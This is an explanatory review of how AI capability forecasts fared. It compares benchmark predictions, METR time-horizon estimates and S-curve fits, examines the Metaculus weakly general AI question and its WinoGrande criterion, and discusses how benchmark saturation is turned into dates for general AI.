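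The AI Futures Project also overestimated progress in *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might develop. It predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress on the quantities in the scenario ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on coding time horizons almost exactly matched a central run of the model behind the scenario, but was two-thirds as fast as the published graph showed. That graph contained an error.

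### Six statistical methods and their predictions

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared statistical methods that could replace human judgement. The methods start from either a model's training compute or its release date, and predict its benchmark score in one of three ways:

- directly, with an S-curve
- through a general score called PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many other benchmarks
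- through the model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena

Combining the two starting points with the three routes gives six methods. To test them, the researchers took 38 models with results on six benchmarks and divided them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that were the best of their time. The typical errors (root mean square) were as follows.

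| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |

Release date probably works well because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date in their forecasts because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, but many lacked the scores needed for PC-1. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

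In February 2025 they published two sets of predictions for January 2026, one for models using a simple set of tools and one for models using the best publicly known set-up. Both can be compared with the survey and with the scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
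| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best set-up was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. These errors were somewhat larger on average than the backtest suggested. On both tests, the statistical method's errors were nearly the same as those of the people in the survey. This suggests that the scores were unexpected, and that replacing judgement with a formula wouldn't have helped much. The method also assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified could reach 100%, which would have pushed its forecast up if some of the problems are faulty.

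The RE-Bench forecast was the least accurate. The researchers predicted that models would match the experts around December 2026, but models had done so by the end of 2025. That was at least a year early, though within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because their method left out reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering. They had also fitted the RE-Bench curve to scores that METR obtained with little effort to get the best performance from the models, so the forecast was not for the best possible score.

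The choice of set-up had a larger effect than any of these errors. It changed the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 33 points and the expected date of a 90% score from March 2026 to January 2028.

### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, came third in the 2025 survey, although she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. On January 14, 2026, she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year.

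The record time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the record would reach just under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) calls the forecast much too conservative and gives a new guess of more than 100 hours.

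On a steady path from the old record to 24 hours, the horizon would have reached 12 hours in early July, so Opus 4.6 was about five months early. But the same path gives 6.6 hours for February, which is within METR's very wide interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours), so the horizon estimate alone was weak evidence against Cotra's forecast. She relied more on the individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

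It may never be clear which of Cotra's two forecasts was better. METR's original chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 16 hours, so by that chart the median of her January forecast was too high. But METR was running out of long enough tasks by then, as Cotra had foreseen, and the longer ones it added in November changed the test she was forecasting.

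In August she also reviewed ten less formal predictions for the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. It was roughly on track in logistics, where AI was still far from organising a wedding. She notes that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

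### The Wharton S-curve

Another well-known forecast based on the time-horizon trend missed in the other direction. The preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data fit a coming plateau as well as exponential growth. METR had considered an S-curve and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had been the best of their time, up to November 2025, and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025.

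An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The inflection date falls between the releases of o3, which had a horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes, and GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was three times that ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval was above four hours. Opus 4.5 had probably passed the ceiling already. Cotra quoted its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes in January, before the preprint came out, but Opus 4.5 wasn't among the 15 models.

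Ge and colleagues' fitting method made an early bend more likely to appear. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Predicting eight minutes for GPT-4 instead of four adds 16 to the total, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds nearly 190. A handful of recent models therefore determined the curve. By this measure, their curve fits better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

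Their second model is more interesting, because it explains why growth might look exponential and then stop. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability from ordinary training, and "reasoning" is what later training in step-by-step reasoning adds (zero for models without it). Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. New technologies tend to improve fastest soon after they appear, so reasoning could keep the total growing after base ability begins to level off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first curve bends, then grows at a falling rate, and levels off after the last curve bends. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend assumes that another breakthrough as large as reasoning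 will arrive in time.

The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens after that. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so its result could refute the simple S-curve but couldn't distinguish the combined curve from METR's exponential.

Critics mostly targeted the simple curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares it to official forecasts that kept predicting an end to the growth of solar power. Exponential growth always slows eventually, but seldom at the moment someone analyses it. The essay suggests that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that began in 2019, this gives a 22% chance of ending within two years. That is a reasonable default, but Ge and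 colleagues had proposed a cause. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* claims that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the paper in real time, but this is true only of the simple curve.

Later evidence fits the two-part model less well. In spring 2026, METR measured a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas doubling every seven months from o3 would have given between six and seven. Both models' forecasts were therefore too low even before they were due to diverge. METR's November update then found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, months after the predicted start of the plateau. Ge and colleagues had predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough, but they didn't define a breakthrough in advance, so almost no result could refute their hypothesis.

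Ge and colleagues had a stronger argument about the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results, including one that levels off, and found that all four matched the past about equally well. Three of them put a one-month horizon between November 2027 and September 2028, and the fourth almost never reached it. Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. They repeated that aim in the ICML 2026 version, under the less cautious title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

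### Where the large errors occur

Most of the large misses were underestimates of progress: MATH and MMLU in 2022, the olympiad gold medal, Cybench, and time horizons in 2026. SWE-bench Verified is the main exception, and people who already expected very fast progress made most of the overestimates. The tendency to underestimate is too weak to justify adding a few points to every forecast. Extending the existing trend is a sensible starting point. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation across the 38 questions that had resolved, though many of those questions concerned quantities outside AI that change slowly.

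Forecast errors depend heavily on where scores stand when the forecast is made, and they have been small in points when scores were near a ceiling. On Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), the community forecast was 90.5 and the result was 90.4. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, another name for MMLU, the final median was 86.6% and the result was 86.4%. The MMLU result was GPT-4's score, so forecasters who updated after March 2023 only had to predict whether another model would beat it before the deadline.

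Near a benchmark's ceiling, a smaller error in score can mean a larger error in time. Suppose that log odds rose steadily through 2025 and that both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified have a ceiling of 100%. Cybench would then have reached its forecast score of 62% around midyear, so its 20-point error amounts to about six months. SWE-bench Verified began the year at 71.7% and would have needed about another year at the same pace to rise from 80.9% to its forecast score of 88%, so its seven-point error amounts to about a year.

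When scores are near zero, forecasts can be badly wrong on both measures. Scores on MATH rose from 7% to 50% in a day, and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% within two months of its release. Near-zero scores give forecasters little to extrapolate from, so one commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. With hindsight, the commenter thought forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance even to a score of 80% on MATH.

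## WinoGrande in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Metaculus also hosts a forecast that depends partly on WinoGrande. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked members when somebody would announce a single AI system able to pass four tests, one of which requires a certain WinoGrande score. About 1,800 people have answered, and their median is often quoted in arguments about when general AI will arrive.

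The Metaculus question originally had a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In the original text, Anthony wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks. He thought it arguably set a somewhat lower bar than another Metaculus question, about machines matching people in an adversarial test. By March 2023 the title referred to "weakly general AI", as in Our World in Data's republished copy from that month, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020).

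The system must be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", such as WinoGrande or a comparable dataset on which people score above 90%
- reach the 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016) on the maths section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages
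- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

Anthony described these as easy for a typical college-educated person. He also required the system to be "unified", not four specialised programs bundled together. It had to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game.

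A developer can settle the question by demonstrating such a system, or just by stating confidently and credibly that it has one. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The answer is the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. The vote may come later, so the correct answer could be a date that has already passed.

### The Turing test and the SAT

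In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His tally relies on three different systems, so it doesn't meet the requirement for a unified system, and each of the three claims has its own problems.

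The Loebner Prize reserved its silver medal for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation, and no program ever won it. Whether GPT-4.5 would have won it depends on the judges. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, most commercial models will politely refuse, while a person would probably respond quite differently. Developers could presumably train a model to avoid such giveaways, but the question counts only systems that exist. Anthony's criterion doesn't require the judges to try to catch the machine out, so a success against ordinary judges may be enough. But it does require the system to pass "reliably", which a single experiment can't establish.

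OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT maths section, well above the 600 required. However, OpenAI gave the model the questions as text, with images only where a question included one, and the criterion calls for images of the whole pages. Later models routinely read page images, so the format is unlikely to still be an obstacle.

Training data was a bigger obstacle. The original wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, though it accepted other maths problems if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams. Developers train on much of the public web, where practice exams are easy to find, and seldom publish what they used. Even if a model had met the score requirement in 2023, people outside the company might not have been able to tell whether it met the training data requirement. They would also have disagreed about whether reworded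 SAT problems were distinct enough.

Metaculus has since dropped the limit. The March 2023 copy still contains it, and forecasters were still citing it as an obstacle in 2024. The most likely reason is that nobody could check compliance, but that is a guess. The change affects comparisons between old and new medians, because people who forecast before it were answering a harder question.

### "Robust version" and "comparable data set"

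GPT-3 should not be credited with meeting the Winograd criterion, because in few-shot testing it scored below 90% on both WinoGrande and the original Winograd sentences. UNICORN passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, but it was a fine-tuned text model that couldn't process an image of an exam page or play a video game. General-purpose models have come close to 90%. NVIDIA's 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B gives 89.5% for the base model, one point above Claude 3 Opus.

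Strictly, none of these scores shows that a system capable of the other three tasks has met this criterion, though some model almost certainly has. The capability index described earlier implies that GPT-5 would score about 93%, and anyone with access to a current model could check in an afternoon.

A panel might still have to decide which test counts, because Anthony mentioned WinoGrande only as an example. "Robust" seems intended to exclude the original 273 Winograd sentences. People score above 90% on those, but so did a language model in November 2019, two months before the question opened. That alone doesn't rule them out, since that system was specialised and the question requires a single system to pass every test. But "robust" most naturally refers to what WinoGrande added, which was many more items and a filter against shortcuts.

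Suppose a developer announces a score of 91% on WinoGrande, and someone else measures the same model at 83% on WinoWhat, the reworded version. Drops of that size were ordinary in the WinoWhat experiments. The question's wording favours the developer, because "robust" describes the test, not the model's performance, and WinoGrande is the one test that Anthony named. A sceptic could argue that a score isn't robust if it falls when the sentences change, but would have a better case if the developer had chosen an unfamiliar test.

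The phrase "comparable data set" is even looser. The Estonian translation of WinoGrande appears to qualify, since both people who labelled it scored above 90%, although few American college graduates can read Estonian. Requiring that people score above 90% excludes tests that are too ambiguous, but not easy ones. If a developer wrote a thousand simple pronoun problems on which people score 99%, the word "comparable" would be the only grounds for rejecting them.

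The criterion also doesn't specify how the model should be trained. Anthony originally restricted training on SAT exams but not on Winograd items, so a general-purpose model would satisfy the wording even if it had been fine-tuned on WinoGrande's 40,000 training items or had memorised the public validation answers. A strict panel might reject the model in either case, but it would have to rely more on the question's purpose than on its text.

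These ambiguities probably won't decide whether the question resolves, since the strongest models should pass under most interpretations. They could matter more if the last remaining criterion is met and the panel has to identify, in retrospect, the first system that met all four.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple full of traps and has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Programs that learn by trial and error therefore get very little feedback. Atari researchers usually train programs on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second, so Anthony's limit of 100 hours was demanding in 2020.

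*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an account of trying out OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, describes the question as resolved in spirit but still open because of its video-game criterion. It traces the change to two systems from 2020, GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57. But Operator itself struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. That is a reason not to treat the game as a technicality, since playing it well requires judging distances, such as how far away a ledge is.

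More recent models are much better at games. In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play all of Portal, a 3D puzzle game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571 at list prices. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, the same model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

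Neither result would meet the criterion even if the game had been the Atari one. CozyBlaze's software gave the model the player's position as well as screenshots, but Anthony allowed "just visual inputs". The software also paused Portal while the model computed its next move. That is easier to defend, because the limit is the *equivalent* of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests counting only time in the game. On that reading, the Portal run used very little of the allowance, since the video lasts about two hours with the pauses edited out.

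The software around the model also makes a large difference to its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. A panel would have to decide whether a model plus such software is one unified system. It probably is, as long as the same model performs every task, since Anthony was trying to exclude collections of specialised programs.

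A language model's training data probably includes walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, which may give it the layout of the rooms before it starts playing. Anthony limited hours of play but not training on text, so the wording allows this, though it isn't the kind of learning that made the game a hard test in 2020.

A serious attempt with a current model might cost no more than the Portal run did. If so, the question may still be open mainly because nobody has published a suitable attempt, or because people have tried, failed and said little about it.

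### The stricter companion question

A second question opened in August 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It omits the word "weakly" and has harder criteria, which only some people need to be able to meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces most of them:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio. The judges have instructions to unmask the machine and to ask questions that favour the human participants.
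- With suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% across the subjects of MMLU, the broad academic exam.
- It solves programming problems at the level of a job interview, with only its first answer counting.

"Reliably" is a weaker requirement here than it might seem, because one demonstration is enough for the Turing test or the model car. The system must again be unified. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the question that a special committee can also resolve by majority vote.

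The exam and the programming test are benchmark thresholds like WinoGrande's, and models' scores on both have risen towards the maximum, as they have on WinoGrande. The car task requires physical assembly, so a system that could do every office job but couldn't fit small parts together would fail it. The companion question could therefore stay open long after AI had transformed most desk work.

Some people nevertheless think the criteria are too easy. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator not feeling comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still pass.

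### How the medians have moved

Metaculus updates the community median as people revise their forecasts, so a quoted median means little without the date it was recorded. The table collects dated copies of the median from Metaculus, Longterm Wiki and other pages that quoted the site. The third column shows the time from the date of each copy to the median forecast date for weakly general AI.

| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | Time remaining | General AI |
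|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | May 2027 | 29 months | 2031 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | 24 months | April 2033 |
| March 20, 2026 | April 11, 2028 | 25 months | August 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| Between late July and October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 10 to 13 months | November 8, 2030 |

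From October 2025 to June 2026, the median Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved later by about as much time as passed. It had also moved later before then. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median was October 18, 2025. On October 30, 2025, the median was still two years away.

Between June and the last copy, the median for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier and the median for general AI moved more than two years earlier. In June, the middle half of Metaculus's distribution for weakly general AI ran from November 2026 to March 2032. In the last copy, it runs from September 2026 to November 2029, so most of the change came from people abandoning the later dates.

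### What the forecasters are forecasting

People disagree about whether the Metaculus median is a forecast of when AI will meet the four written criteria or of when general AI, as forecasters imagine it, will arrive. Critics of how people quote the median insist that it applies only to the written criteria. On that reading, anyone who uses it as a date for AGI also needs to argue that a system that passes these four tests would be generally intelligent, a step that the headline makes easy to skip.

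Other critics doubt that forecasters read the criteria closely. In 2024 the median was around 2027, although the question then seemed to require a chatbot that wouldn't reveal itself as an AI by refusing requests, and a developer willing to show that its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Neither looked likely within three years. These critics think forecasters were going by their general sense of how fast AI was improving. Others reply that experienced Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's small print differs from its title, and lose points if they don't.

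One way to compare the two readings is to look at a narrower Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). In August 2025, its median forecast was February 2026 for an AI that could learn the game in under 30 minutes, 1/200th of the time that Anthony allows. Yet two months later, the median for weakly general AI was still October 2027. These dates are hard to reconcile if the Atari game was the main reason the weakly general AI question had not resolved. But only 61 people had answered the narrower question, so the two groups of forecasters may have disagreed. Some forecasters may also have been allowing for a long wait before anyone tested a single system on all four tasks.

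The steady two-year wait fits the literal reading fairly well. If forecasters thought that AI could probably meet the criteria but didn't know when anyone would try, each month without an announcement would push the date back by about a month. The date for general AI didn't recede in the same way over that period. But the later fall in both medians points towards the other reading, since assembling a racing-car kit and playing an Atari game have little in common except that both depend on AI getting better. The median probably mixes the two kinds of forecast, in proportions that nobody has measured.

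The companion question seems to have the same problem, or at least a misleading title. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the latest median is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups of people don't add up exactly, but a forecaster could consistently hold both views by expecting robots to lag behind. In that case, the November 2030 date is partly a forecast of when robots will be able to assemble model cars.

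The criteria can mislead in either direction as a guide to AI's effects. All four of Anthony's tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to complete a project that takes several weeks. A system could also take over a great deal of office work before anyone tested it on an Atari game, or while it still failed the Turing test because it refused to discuss chemical weapons.

Confusing the two questions can even reverse the apparent trend. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about five months later. But the background note to Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* makes it look as if forecasters moved AGI more than three years earlier, because it gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 as of December 2024 and a date of October 31, 2027, as of December 2025. The second date is for weakly general AI, while the first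 appears to be for the companion question.

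## From a saturated benchmark to a date for general AI

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly when a model will match the human baseline on WinoGrande. To turn that date into a date for general AI, the forecaster has to accept four claims:

- A model will reach the threshold by the stated date.
- A model that reaches it has the skill that the benchmark was built to test.
- The skill carries over from test items to real work.
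- Someone can estimate how long AI will then need to acquire everything else that general AI requires.

Benchmark projections support only the first claim, which is usually the most secure of the four. Even on MATH, where forecasters were badly wrong, models reached the score only about three years earlier than predicted. But estimates of the time between saturating a benchmark and reaching general AI range from a few months to several decades.

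### What passing WinoGrande showed

UNICORN passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021, and ST-MoE passed the human majority-vote score in 2022. More than four years later, general AI has not arrived, and the Metaculus crowd still places even weakly general AI in the future.

The argument failed at the inference from score to skill. Both systems had been trained on WinoGrande items, so they could plausibly have passed without a general grasp of what words refer to. A pass is good evidence of a skill only if a model without the skill would probably have failed. By that standard, good scores on dozens of unrelated tests, from a model that has seen a few examples of each, are much better evidence than a good score from a model tuned for one test. Finnveden relied on this point in 2020 when he argued that GPT-3's scores were relevant to automation.

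### The 2020 exchange about automation

Finnveden thought that a single model with near-optimal scores on many few-shot benchmarks would be easy to adapt to a range of paid tasks, but he didn't think it would be enough to automate most of the economy. The natural language processing researcher who answered him doubted even that the model would be easy to adapt to paid tasks, and took benchmark trends "with a big grain of salt" as a guide to automation.

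One of the researcher's reasons was that jobs involve more than turning an input into the right output. A judge has to give reasons that are consistent with the rules and answer for the decision. A journalist decides what is news, persuades sources to talk, judges which of them to trust and agrees with them on how to use what they say. GPT-3 could write articles that readers mistook for human work, but passing for human is not a journalist's task. Without the rest of the job, a journalist would only be rewording printed sources, which software could already do.

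The researcher also expected problems when models are connected to ordinary software. Programs depend on each part behaving exactly as specified, so one wrong output can cause much larger failures elsewhere. For example, a model that talks with a customer must also trigger the right action in a booking system. The researcher concluded that for many tasks, AI becomes worth using only when it is almost perfect, and extrapolated curves are least reliable at that level of accuracy. For the other tasks, the researcher thought models were already good enough and something other than accuracy was holding automation back.

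Finnveden replied that people have automated a great deal in two centuries with machines that can't explain what they do. He granted that driving a car demands better than 99.99% accuracy, but thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be good enough for many other uses. Google Translate and spell checkers were already popular despite higher error rates. He expected connecting a capable language model to other software to take less than a year of engineering.

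The researcher's last point was that turning a valuable job into a benchmark, with clear inputs and a fair scoring rule, is a large part of the work of automating it. Once someone has done this, automating the job may not require a great advance in AI. If the job has no benchmark of its own, a high score on some other test mainly shows that the test differs from the job.

Finnveden was right about software, since today's models routinely operate other programs. In tests from 2026, the researcher's claim about near-perfect accuracy also held up well for whole pieces of work. Breadth of skill did matter, but it made models useful as assistants long before they could take over a job.

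### The link to biological anchors

Finnveden also used benchmark scores to check a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra had drafted the forecast in 2020. Her "biological anchors" model estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford it. In its main version, the estimate starts from the amount of computation in a human brain and assumes that the AI needs roughly as much for each second of activity. That suggests a number of parameters, and the number of parameters suggests how many training examples the system needs. Then

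training compute = FLOP per second of activity × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

The horizon length is how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it acted well. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon length, because the answer arrives at once, while running a company has a long one. Horizon length differs from METR's time horizon.

Nobody knew how many parameters a model needs to match people, even at tasks with the shortest horizon length. Finnveden proposed using benchmark curves to guess the number, by finding the model size at which scores become near-optimal. He had estimated that reaching such scores would take five to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. Under the scaling law he used, a model trained efficiently with that much compute would have about 130 trillion to 490 trillion parameters. Cotra's median estimate was also in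 the hundreds of trillions, so Finnveden took the benchmarks as some evidence that it was about right.

This is a reasonable use of benchmarks, but scores on short tests can't resolve the largest uncertainty, which is the horizon length needed. Lengthening the horizon from a second to an hour multiplies the compute by 3,600.

Six years later, we can roughly check Finnveden's forecast. If better methods have cut the compute needed to a third each year since GPT-3, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit for most of 2026's Claude models, is equivalent to one trained with about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2020 methods. That is within his range for near-optimal scores, about 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Models have more or less exhausted the tests he plotted, and people still do most office work, as he expected at that point.

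### Adding up the gaps

The AI 2027 scenario rests partly on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which tries more explicitly to estimate what remains after a benchmark is saturated. Its "benchmarks and gaps" method forecasts when there will be a superhuman coder, a system that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its compute. General AI would come later, and the scenario forecasts that stage separately.

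1. They chose five of the seven machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best person could achieve in eight hours. That is really a threshold, since they put the ceiling nearer 2.
2. They fitted an S-curve to the record scores, which reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. They then set their own ranges by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.
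3. They listed what a model that saturated RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress each gap would take at the pace of 2024.
4. A simulation drew a value for each gap and added them up, thousands of times. The draws were positively correlated, because an AI that finds one gap hard will probably find the others hard too.
5. The simulation converted these months into calendar time. It let AI speed up research along the way, slowed the growth of compute and staff from about 2028, and allowed for companies having better models in-house than they release.

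Two professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch also estimated the gaps. The table gives median estimates, in months.

| What the model still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
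| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's largest gap shows how they arrived at such figures. He guessed that a model saturating RE-Bench would complete tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and that a superhuman coder would at first need to complete tasks of about 89 hours. That is a 33-fold increase, or five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months per doubling. The simulation, which included the uncertainty in all three numbers, gave a median of 18 months.

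The estimate for the feedback gap has less evidence behind it. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score as it works and submit the best of many attempts. Lifland guessed that removing the many attempts would set a model back 1 to 18 months. He thought this setback made up 5% to 50% of the distance to really vague work, and that a model able to do month-long projects would already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance. Combining the three ranges gives about 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of six. The professionals' median was three times as long.

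The forecasts varied as widely as their inputs. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. All three forecasts had 2027 among the most likely single years, even though two of the medians were later, because the distributions have very long tails.

### Corrections to the method

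Lifland revised the simulation within a month in response to comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. The original had overestimated how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and correcting this alone added eight months to the median. With the other changes, the median moved to March 2030. Lifland accepted most of what the criticism implied for the model but still gave a substantial probability to a superhuman coder by 2027.

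In December 2025 the authors reported an error in the code. Let m₀ be AI's speed-up of research at the start, m₁ the speed-up at the superhuman coder, and f the fraction of the way between them. They had meant to use

speed-up = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^f

but the code left out the subtraction and addition of 1. With m₀ = 1.1 and m₁ = 8.5, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87, and the code gave 3.06. The error had brought the median forward by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

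The disclaimer is fair, especially for the gaps, which add the most time to the forecast. If Lifland's range for RE-Bench is counted from April 2025, its median falls about 18 months later, in October 2026. The gaps then add 42 months of work. Less than a third of the total comes from the benchmark, and much of the rest comes from multiplying guesses, so better data on RE-Bench can't improve the forecast much. Jurkovic's range, counted the same way, has its median around the end of 2025, when the best score was still only 1.13. That error changes the final date far less than the disagreement over vague goals does.

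Even so, the method is better than going straight from a high score to a date, because forecasters have to write down what they think the benchmark leaves out, and readers can replace any number they find implausible. Lifland noted that his own numbers might be too low, because he and others had repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improved on tasks that are easy to check, and had then seen less practical effect than they expected.

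Manifold has a market on this "benchmark gap", the lag between benchmark success and usefulness. The lag must depend heavily on the benchmark. For WinoGrande and general AI, it is over four years and still growing, whereas a test made of actual work orders would have hardly any lag. A single number for the gap is therefore of little use without a named test and a definition of usefulness.

Researchers at Epoch AI tried to estimate the gap another way, by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. A forecaster can then track the lowest-rated tasks, which may prevent full automation long after the average rating is high.

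### From time horizons to research speed-up

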